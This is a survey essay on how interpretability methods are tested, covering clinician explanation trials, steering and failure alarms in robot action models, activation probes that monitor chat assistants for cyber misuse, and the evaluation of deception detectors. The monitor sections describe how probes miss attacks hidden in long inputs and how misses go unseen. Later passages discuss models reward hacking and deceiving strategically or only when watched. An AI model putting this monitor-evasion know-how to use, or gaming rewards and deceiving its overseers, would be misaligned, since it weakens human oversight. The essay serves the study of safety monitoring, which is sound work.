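According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians didn't act on this information, which is understandable because a heat map only marks a place in the image. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the bones has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age and then decide to disregard its prediction. Jabbour concluded that developers need tools that tell clinicians why a model decided as it did "in a way that they can understand".

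In the dog-breed experiment, people with a warning and a SmoothGrad map still didn't reject the flawed model. Their hesitation was reasonable, because the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly in models that ignored it, so the explanation was at fault, not the users. In the fraud trial, by contrast, the analysts may have read faithful explanations correctly and still learned nothing they needed to know.

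Researchers can separate these possibilities by testing the explanation before testing the person. They check the explanation without users, against a planted cue or an intervention. If it passes, they give it to users and see whether they act on it. A disappointing trial of an explanation that failed the first check is little evidence about the users. Deliberately wrong explanations are a useful control in the user trial, because people who do as well with them as with the real ones are not using the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used this control in ten cases, shuffling which factors went with which contributions to a recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors.

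Models simple enough to read make it easier to test how well people use what they see, because there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, varying how many features it used and whether participants could see its workings. People who could see inside a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were lay people, so professionals might do better.

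### Where explanations have helped

The clearest recent success comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists on telling melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. In the first phase they saw a model's diagnosis. In the second they also saw an explanation that named the features dermatologists use and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

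The study rightly compared the explanations with the prediction alone. But participants always saw the explanations second, on the same images, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice. A group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown how much. The model scored 86.5 per cent on images from its own sources and 76.9 per cent on images from elsewhere, so the benefit of its explanations might also differ at clinics in other places.

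Other studies with positive results have weaker designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. Reading the images a second time and seeing the model's opinion could both have contributed to the improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit, but the advice in that study was always correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will look beneficial in such a study, but could do harm when some of the advice is wrong.

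Results also vary with the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested feature attribution on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. A given method helped people understand the model much more in some scenarios than in others. A company therefore takes a considerable risk if it picks a method because it did well in somebody else's application.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed research up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. They describe this research as growing but "methodologically fragile", and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. In several studies, explanations that used medical concepts or similar past cases were associated with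 better decisions as well as better opinions of the system. Feature attribution was more often associated with better opinions, and its effect on decisions was less clear.

The evidence in 2026 favours explanations in the terms a specialist already uses over heat maps, but it is weak, and the gain in the dermatology trial was under three percentage points. Some newer trials are better designed to test whether explanations help. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) compared predictions alone with predictions plus saliency maps for diagnosing genetic syndromes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without help, with a language model's plain answer, with a list of possible diagnoses, or with the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers registered their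 hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

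## Interpretability methods tested on physical robots

In the trials with fraud analysts and doctors, an explanation could help only if somebody read it and acted on it. Tests on robots can skip that step. Researchers change a model's activations, or use them to raise an alarm, and observe what the robot arm does.

Most recent studies use *vision-language-action models*. Developers build these by further training a model that already handles images and text on demonstrations, which are recordings of people guiding a robot through a task. At each step the model receives camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "close the drawer", and it outputs a short sequence of movements. The arm makes some of these movements, then the cameras take new pictures for the next step.

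Each movement a robot makes changes its next input. If an arm closes its gripper just short of a bowl, the resulting scene may not resemble any demonstration, and the robot is more likely to make another mistake. A change to the model's activations that looks harmless on stored data can therefore make a whole task fail. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) passed the activations of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, through sparse autoencoders while the model performed tasks in simulation. The model completed 81 per cent of its tasks when the autoencoder processed each planned movement separately, but only 3 per cent when the autoencoder processed an average over the 50 planned movements, because averaging erased the difference between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing. Even with averaging, the reconstruction scored above 0.95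 on R², a standard measure of fit.

Success is also easy to judge, since anyone can see whether a robot has closed a drawer. Many failures occur without researchers having to plant them. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of that name, reports that these models succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which moving the objects slightly cut the success rate of two well-known models to zero.

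### Steering an arm

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at the feed-forward layers, which make up much of such a network. Each one outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>

Only the weights *a*<sub>i</sub> depend on the input; the vectors *w*<sub>i</sub> are fixed. The researchers listed the words that each vector made most likely and found that many vectors still corresponded to ordinary concepts, even though the model now produced only movements. They then picked vectors for a given concept, such as those whose words included "slow", and held their weights at a high value while the robot worked.

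Simulation tests of this method used the model OpenVLA on ten tasks, with ten attempts at each task for every setting. On average, the gripper moved 27.7 per cent further with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to 148.5 per cent depending on the settings.

The physical tests used π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a UR5 industrial arm. One task was to put a toy penguin in a basket, and the other was to put a toy seal on a plate. The model could not do either without further training, so the researchers recorded 75 demonstrations of the first task at three heights and 120 of the second at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then compared steering against no steering, adding a word such as "low" to the instruction, and raising six random vectors, with ten attempts for each.

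The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Adding words to the prompt had less effect, and random vectors had hardly any. But the "high" and "fast" vectors produced movements much like those without steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's ordinary movements may already have counted as high and fast.

This is reasonable evidence that the "low" vectors affect height, at least when the task and objects are familiar and the heights appeared in the demonstrations. The evidence on speed is weaker. At every step the researchers calculated what the steered model would do, but the arm carried out the unsteered movement, so the test didn't capture how errors from steering accumulate, which is a reason to test on robots in the first place. Three of the six "slow" vectors also stood for words like "safe", so it is unclear whether a concept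 of slowness caused the effect.

Later studies choose their features more carefully. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "gripper closing next". They gave a sparse autoencoder feature one of these names only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, then checked the name on recordings not used to choose it. They also held single features at a high value in simulations with OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while random features of the same strength did not steer the arm.

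Steering can change more than speed or height. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that adds a linear correction to a model's activations to bring a chosen property of its behaviour into a target range. Grant and colleagues report that this method changed which object a real arm picked up and how the arm gripped it.

### Predicting that a task will fail

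An engineer might prefer a warning to a steering wheel. The detector in *SAFE* reads the activations *e* in the model's last layer at each step and adds up a score:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>t</sub>))

Here *g* is a small network trained on successful and failed attempts, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The score rises faster when the activations resemble those of failures, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using successful attempts, so that no more than a chosen share of successes should trigger a false alarm.

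The physical test used a published version of π0-FAST, without further training, to control a Franka Panda arm. The researchers chose 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or pressing a button, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each, for a total of 780 attempts. They trained the detector on ten tasks and held back three, repeating this with five random splits. The table below gives AUROCs for the detector and for a simpler method that only measures how close the current activations are to stored ones from successes and from failures.

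| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, average of four simulated benchmarks | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| *SAFE*, π0-FAST in simulation | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| *SAFE*, π0-FAST on the real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance to stored activations, π0-FAST on the real arm | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On new real-world tasks, the detector would give a successful run a higher failure score than a failed one about a third of the time. It outperforms the simpler method by less than the results vary between splits. It performs much better on familiar tasks, which would be enough for a factory arm that does the same ten jobs every day.

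The drop may have more to do with the tasks than with physics. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed by swinging the arm into odd positions, so failures on different tasks looked alike in the model's internal states. The real tasks were more varied, and the researchers think failures on them had less in common.

Simulation can make a detector look better than it is in other ways. One simulator ended each attempt as soon as the robot succeeded, so failures always lasted longest and a detector could have identified them perfectly by counting steps. The researchers therefore cut all attempts at a task to the same length before scoring them. In one simulated benchmark, the detector also flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step. Such early alarms could be very useful, but they must be based on the starting scene or the instruction rather than on anything the robot has done wrong.

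The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. Attempts at new tasks often did not, and in three of five benchmarks the detector raised more false alarms than the chosen limit. The researchers recorded all the attempts before testing the detector, so no alarm stopped the arm, and the study doesn't show whether stopping it would have saved the task.

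Ahmed and colleagues build their alarm from named features so that they can tell what went wrong, which a single score doesn't show. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, the model may have misjudged where the bowl was or started to close too early. The system reports an early decision to close if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not. On π0.5, the named features detected failures about as well as the full activations (an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988), with half the false alarms. The researchers also tested the system on a physical robot running π0.5.

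Because the alarm is a weighted sum, the researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to it. This explains the alarm faithfully but may not explain the failure. Holding the closing feature at a high value can show that the feature can make the gripper close, but not that it did so in a particular failed attempt. To show that, the researchers would have to suppress the feature in attempts that were about to fail and see whether the gripper then reached the bowl.

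### Tracing failures to demonstrations

The cause of a failure may also lie in the training data. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply it to demonstrations. In simplified form, they calculate

influence of a demonstration = average over attempts of (*R* × *A*)

where *R* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and *A* estimates how much more likely the demonstration made the robot's movements in that attempt. A demonstration that encouraged the movements in failed attempts gets a low score. The researchers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or add the highest-scoring ones from a reserve, and train the robot again.

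The tests used a Franka FR3 arm and three tasks, with 120 to 160 demonstrations of each. Most used a smaller kind of model that learns one task and takes no instructions. The scores for each task came from 25 attempts, and the success of each retrained model was then measured over another 25.

In the first task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, some demonstrations were clumsier than others, and the method raised the success rate by 38 percentage points on average. In the second, the robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin and the rest involved lifting it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin. This made sliding unreliable, and no camera could see the change. The original model slid the bin every time and always failed. After retraining, it succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

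In the third task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. The demonstrations contained a false cue, because the direction of the pull tended to correlate with the background colour. The original model often pulled horizontally in front of a white background, even when this made the upper book fall. Its success rate rose from 44 to 84 per cent.

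Methods that rate demonstrations by quality did badly on the last two tasks. They gave higher ratings to the more uniform movements, which were the ones that failed. This also suggests that the gains did not come just from training on less data. The demonstrations chosen for the smaller model also improved π0, a vision-language-action model, on the rope and bin tasks.

Here the explanation is a prediction that the robot will succeed more often if it is retrained without certain demonstrations. Retraining tests this directly, but only for the demonstrations as a group, not for each one. The researchers used real hardware but built the problems into the tasks, much as others plant flaws in language models.

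In the bin test, the 25 attempts used for scoring took place after the weight had changed, so the method already had data from the new condition. The test therefore doesn't show that the method copes with surprises. The method could also only select from strategies that somebody had demonstrated, so if nobody had lifted the bin, there would have been no good demonstrations to keep.

Orgad and colleagues cite this work as an example of actionable interpretability, noting that it matched the best results with a third of the data. That figure comes from simulation. On another simulated task, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the robot perform worse.

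### One intervention, two explanations

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether the model π0.5 finds the object it has been told to pick up or repeats a path to where that object used to be. They argue that steering one feature cannot answer this, because the object and its location were paired throughout training. Instead, they recorded the model's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations at every step of another. In simulation, the arm followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes.

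They repeated this on a UR10e arm after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, which it completed in 160 of 210 attempts. They recorded it stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl, then swapped the activations:

| What the researchers did | Arm stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Arm moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in the recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
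| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Wrote in random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Grant and colleagues next moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when nothing was there. They conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why it fails when objects move.

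The intervention clearly works, but it would probably also work under the opposite explanation, that the model carefully locates the object. The researchers overwrote layers near the end of the part of the network that generates movements. By that stage, such a model would already have turned the object's location into a movement, so restoring the old activations would bring back the old movement. On the real arm, the researchers even reused the random numbers from which the model had generated the recorded movements. Without the intervention, the arm went to the object's new position.

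Their explanation may still be right, since these models often fail when objects move. But another group saw a version of π0.5 fail this way on real hardware and blamed changes in the part of the model that processes images. A more decisive experiment would alter only the model's information about where the object is and check whether the arm goes to the altered position.

The same study shows that a probe can find information the model hardly uses. A probe on the late activations could tell with over 99 per cent accuracy what kind of instruction a model had received. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

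### From simulation to hardware, a few attempts at a time

These studies don't support a general rule for how much a result shrinks outside simulation. *SAFE* was much less accurate on new tasks, but both the tasks and the setting had changed. Häon and colleagues found that "fast" vectors worked in simulation but apparently not on the arm. These results may not conflict, because the team compared the vectors with "slow" vectors in simulation and with no steering on the arm. Agia and colleagues used different tasks in each setting.

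Grant and colleagues came closest to running the same experiment in simulation and on a real robot arm. The effect was strong in both, though weaker in one direction on the real arm. Their hardware test covered one model and one pair of tasks. In simulation, across more than 420,000 attempts, the effect varied greatly between models. For GR00T N1.5, the recorded task prevailed 57 per cent of the time by one measure and 6.7 per cent by another.

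A small number of attempts can establish a large effect. The robot with the bookshelf succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts before retraining and 21 of 25 after it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 27 to 63 per cent and 65 to 94 per cent, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, although its size is uncertain. The difference between 84 and 88 per cent on the bin is a single attempt and could be luck. Ten attempts are also too few to show that the "high" vectors do nothing, because so small a test could easily miss a modest effect.

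All 26 attempts on the UR10e succeeded, but the true success rate could still be 87 per cent, or about one failure in eight. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty for the same arm, model and table, but would provide little evidence about performance in a different kitchen. Showing that a dangerous failure is rare takes far more attempts, which is why developers of self-driving cars test them over so many miles.

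## Monitors that read activations in live language models

Robot researchers struggle to collect a few dozen attempts, while companies that run chat assistants have far more conversations than anyone can read. A probe can score all of these conversations with little compute, and some companies now use probes this way. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the bottom layer of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic, with AI reviewers and people above them.

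### From activations to an alarm

A probe that monitors a chat assistant for harmful requests reads activations the assistant already computes. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model.

She first runs labelled conversations, some harmful and some harmless, through the assistant. At one layer near the middle, she records the activations *x*<sub>j</sub> for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a conversation *S* with *n* tokens, the score of a linear probe with learned weights *w* is an average:

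*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*<sub>j</sub>

The monitor flags the conversation if σ(*f*(*S*) + *b*) > τ, where *b* is another learned number, σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed requests, so the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The engineer can also set two thresholds and pass the doubtful cases in between to a larger language model. This is a *cascade*:

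- if *f*(*S*) ≤ τ<sub>1</sub>, treat the conversation as harmless;
- if τ<sub>1</sub> < *f*(*S*) < τ<sub>2</sub>, use the larger model's verdict;
- if *f*(*S*) ≥ τ<sub>2</sub>, treat it as harmful.

In a cascade, many of the probe's false alarms lead only to a second check rather than a refusal, so engineers can tolerate more of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first applied this idea to ordinary classifiers. Together with some other improvements, it cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4 without making the system much less robust. Combining linear probes with a classifier then improved detection further. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, each appeared to catch things the other missed.

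### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from questions asked by people who defend computer systems. A student may also have good reasons to ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

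The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using harmful and harmless examples of both short requests and conversations of several turns. They used separate validation data to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs for each design. This data consisted of short attacks and ordinary requests unrelated to coding. For both choices, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, since almost all real requests are harmless.

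The researchers deliberately made the test data different from both. Its ordinary requests were about coding, and it included inputs of up to about a million tokens, which they made by combining a request with whole code repositories. Only one of the probes in the table below was trained on inputs that long. The figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
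|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

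The ordinary linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its token scores over the whole input. If each of the 30 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, the request alone averages 5. When the rest of a 900,000-token input is code, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as for code alone. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't prevent the dilution with so many tokens.

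The redesigned probe scores short stretches of text instead. A small network turns each token's activations into a value *v*<sub>j</sub> and a weight α<sub>j</sub>, and the score is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

*f*(*S*) = max<sub>t</sub> (Σ α<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ α<sub>j</sub>), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

Taking a maximum prevents code elsewhere in the input from diluting the request, but it also gives every stretch of a long input its own chance to cause a false alarm. The linear probe with a running average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The redesigned probe achieved a much better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The attention probe did about as well after training on long inputs, but that training cost 22 times as much.

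The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model about every request. It is less clear how their accuracy compares. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the redesigned probe outperformed all the language models, but in their main results its weighted error was 2.50 per cent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade in which the probe passed 8 per cent of cases to Flash had a lower error than either alone, and a cascade could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so some of the rankings may be due to chance.

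Google has put probes for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this work. The error rates above are only a rough guide to how often the probes are wrong in deployment, because they come from stored data and the long inputs were artificial. Both probes and language-model classifiers also remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

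The study is still a good argument for realistic testing. On short requests the linear probe looked only slightly worse than the others, and a company that tested only short requests might have released a monitor that any long document could defeat. The researchers found the problem because they knew that people send Gemini long inputs and could prepare a test with such inputs.

### Newer monitors and a rival without a probe

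In November, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) took a more elaborate approach in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They wanted to monitor Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI, during long tasks in which it uses tools. Their probe is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary at every token, so each score takes account of the earlier conversation. They trained it on about a million passages, each with its own label, so that it would learn where in a conversation the harm occurs.

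The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in the validation data. The probe then caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in the test data, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The gap was much smaller for detecting whether a conversation contained anything harmful, with 94.1 per cent for the probe and 92.6 per cent for Kimi K3. With a stricter limit of false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2 per cent of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 64.9 per cent.

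This comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the same language model labelled both the training data and the test data. This judge answered a series of policy questions about each passage. The probe was trained on a million of the judge's labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On 1,750 single requests from an outside benchmark, the language models separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. That could be because the benchmark's labels didn't come from the judge, or because the requests were much shorter than the conversations in the probe's training data.

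The probe's error rates also depended heavily on where the conversations came from, even though the thresholds stayed the same:

| Source of the conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's automated attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | none included | 0.56% |

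The 19.3 per cent figure is imprecise, with a standard error of almost nine points. But the difference between the automated attacks and deployment data is clear, and it is larger at the stricter setting, where detection falls from 92.1 per cent on the automated attacks to 72.7 per cent on deployment data. If Alfano and colleagues had tested only on conversations they generated themselves, they would have considerably overestimated the monitor's performance.

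Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model instead of its users. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to work one out. Goodfire found this in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. It built a probe by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond such examples and catch cases that language models miss when they read a model's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

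*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no probe. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones.

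A probe's low computing needs are less of an advantage over this alternative, because Claude has already processed the conversation when it receives the instruction to assess it. The assessment adds less than 2 per cent to the computing, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* ("Every chat record must pass a secret review"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The article also describes an experiment on unfamiliar kinds of harm, in which Claude caught at least 80 per cent of the fraud in the test after Anthropic left all examples of fraud out of the training data.

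Probes still have one clear advantage over self-assessment because they can score each token as it appears and stop a response halfway. Self-assessment begins only after the answer, and Anthropic uses it to find accounts for its staff to investigate, not to block requests. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests a combination of the two approaches called "prompted probing", in which researchers add a question to the text and train a probe on the activations that follow.

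### False alarms and unseen misses

Once a monitor is running on live traffic, the company can count false alarms by having people review the conversations it flags. Blocked users also complain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company expected to frustrate legitimate users, because its classifiers would send many harmless biology questions to a less capable model. However, users whose harmful requests get through have no reason to report the monitor's mistake.

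Suppose the company's assistant handles a million conversations in a day, 100 of them harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of this detector's flags are correct, although most people would call it a good detector. This is because the *base rate*, the share of conversations that are harmful, is so low. Goodfire's probes face a much easier situation, because at least half of all attempts involve reward hacking, so even a mediocre detector's flags would be right more often than not.

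A cascade reduces the number of false alarms. If a larger model with the same error rates reviewed every flagged conversation, about 100 false alarms and 81 correct ones would remain. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because the larger model is probably more likely to flag the harmless conversations that the probe flagged than other harmless ones. The larger model also can't catch any of the 10 conversations that the probe missed.

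The company doesn't know about those 10. Its staff could read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, but they should expect to find only

10,000 × 10 / 989,911 ≈ 0.1

of them, so they will most likely find nothing. This would not be reassuring. If the monitor had caught the same 90 conversations but missed 100, the expected number would be about one, and the staff would still have a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing. The check can hardly distinguish a monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations from one that catches fewer than half. The reviewers' own mistakes would also swamp the result. If they misjudged one harmless conversation in a thousand, they would report about ten misses, none of them real.

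To measure misses, the company therefore needs another way to find harmful conversations. It can read conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common. OpenAI has a more refined method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. Targeted searches like these find more misses per hour of reading, but they can overlook harm unlike anything the classifiers were trained to recognise.

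A second detector can also reveal what the first one missed. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In one case, a customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations, according to 凤凰网.

The overlap between two detectors allows a rough estimate of the total number of harmful conversations, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the probe finds 90 harmful conversations, self-assessment finds 80, and 72 are on both lists, the estimate is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. This works only if the detectors miss conversations independently. The estimate will usually be too low, because it leaves out harm that neither detector can recognise. The 78 per cent figure for self-assessment is similarly limited, because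 it is a share of what another classifier flagged, not of all misuse.

The company could instead insert harmful conversations and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Inserted cases give an exact detection rate, but only for the kinds of harm someone thought to include. Reviewers can usually recognise a request for a cyberattack when they read one, but a lie is much harder to recognise.

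### A working alarm or a correct interpretation

If the company's probe works well for a year, the engineer has evidence that some pattern in the activations accompanied harmful requests in that year's traffic. This does not establish that she has found how the assistant represents harmful intent. The pattern could reflect formatting, like the brackets that Smith and colleagues found in their data, in which case the monitor would fail once the formatting changed.

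A monitor can also fail when the interpretation is correct. The two linear probes in the Gemini study differed only in how they combined the scores of individual tokens, so the activations contained the information that one probe missed in long attacks.

Making a probe a better alarm may also make it worse evidence about the model. If a linear probe succeeds, the information must be present in the activations in a simple form, though Méloux and colleagues would still want a comparison with random networks. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 weights and was trained on a million labelled passages, so it can compute a good deal from whatever information about the text the activations contain. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how Beam represents harm. This doesn't matter to a company that only wants an alarm, and a company can get one through self-assessment,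 without interpreting activations at all.

Goodfire offers some evidence about what its probe detects. Its researchers looked for internet texts that strongly activated the probe's direction. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps but cheated by hiding information in the maps. The direction came from simple code examples, which share little with these texts except the idea of gaming a measure. This is better evidence that the probe detects a general concept than a high detection rate would be.

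This evidence does not show that models "know" they are reward hacking, which is the claim in the paper's title. A few texts that strongly activate the direction reveal little about what else activates it more weakly, and a model could represent the idea of cheating without using it when it cheats. Steering would be a more direct test. If subtracting the direction made a model cheat less without harming its honest work, and subtracting random directions of equal size did not, then the direction probably contributes to the cheating.

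## Testing deception detectors without confirmed cases of deception

Suppose the company's assistant can also work on code, and it reports that all the tests passed when the log shows that two failed. Anyone can check that the report is false. But whether the assistant lied depends on what it believed and was trying to achieve, which the log doesn't record. The assistant may have misread the output, or training may have given it a habit of reporting success at the end of every job.

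To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say they think researchers don't have such examples, and argue that this lack is the main obstacle to progress on deception detection. They define *strategic deception* as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Developers can measure cruder faults, such as flattery, from behaviour alone, but a model that understands its situation might behave well whenever anyone is measuring it.

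### When a false statement is a lie

An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes and would stop if the bluff clearly wasn't working. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably also deceives by reflex. It is harder to classify a model that was trained to summarise loan applications and learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got its bias past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex here too, but they would want to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts before labelling it.

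Role-play causes a different difficulty, because a model isn't lying when it writes a dishonest character's lines in a story. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real applications.

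A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it, whereas it nearly always dropped the characters it played in MASK when asked to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was mistaken rather than lying.

Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its actions fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

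### Five workarounds

The simplest way to reduce the problem is to ignore intent and look for *known falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing the opposite. These are easier to produce than strategic lies, and a detector for them would catch much strategic deception. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether false statements in fiction count as known falsehoods. The detector would also miss misleading statements that are literally true.

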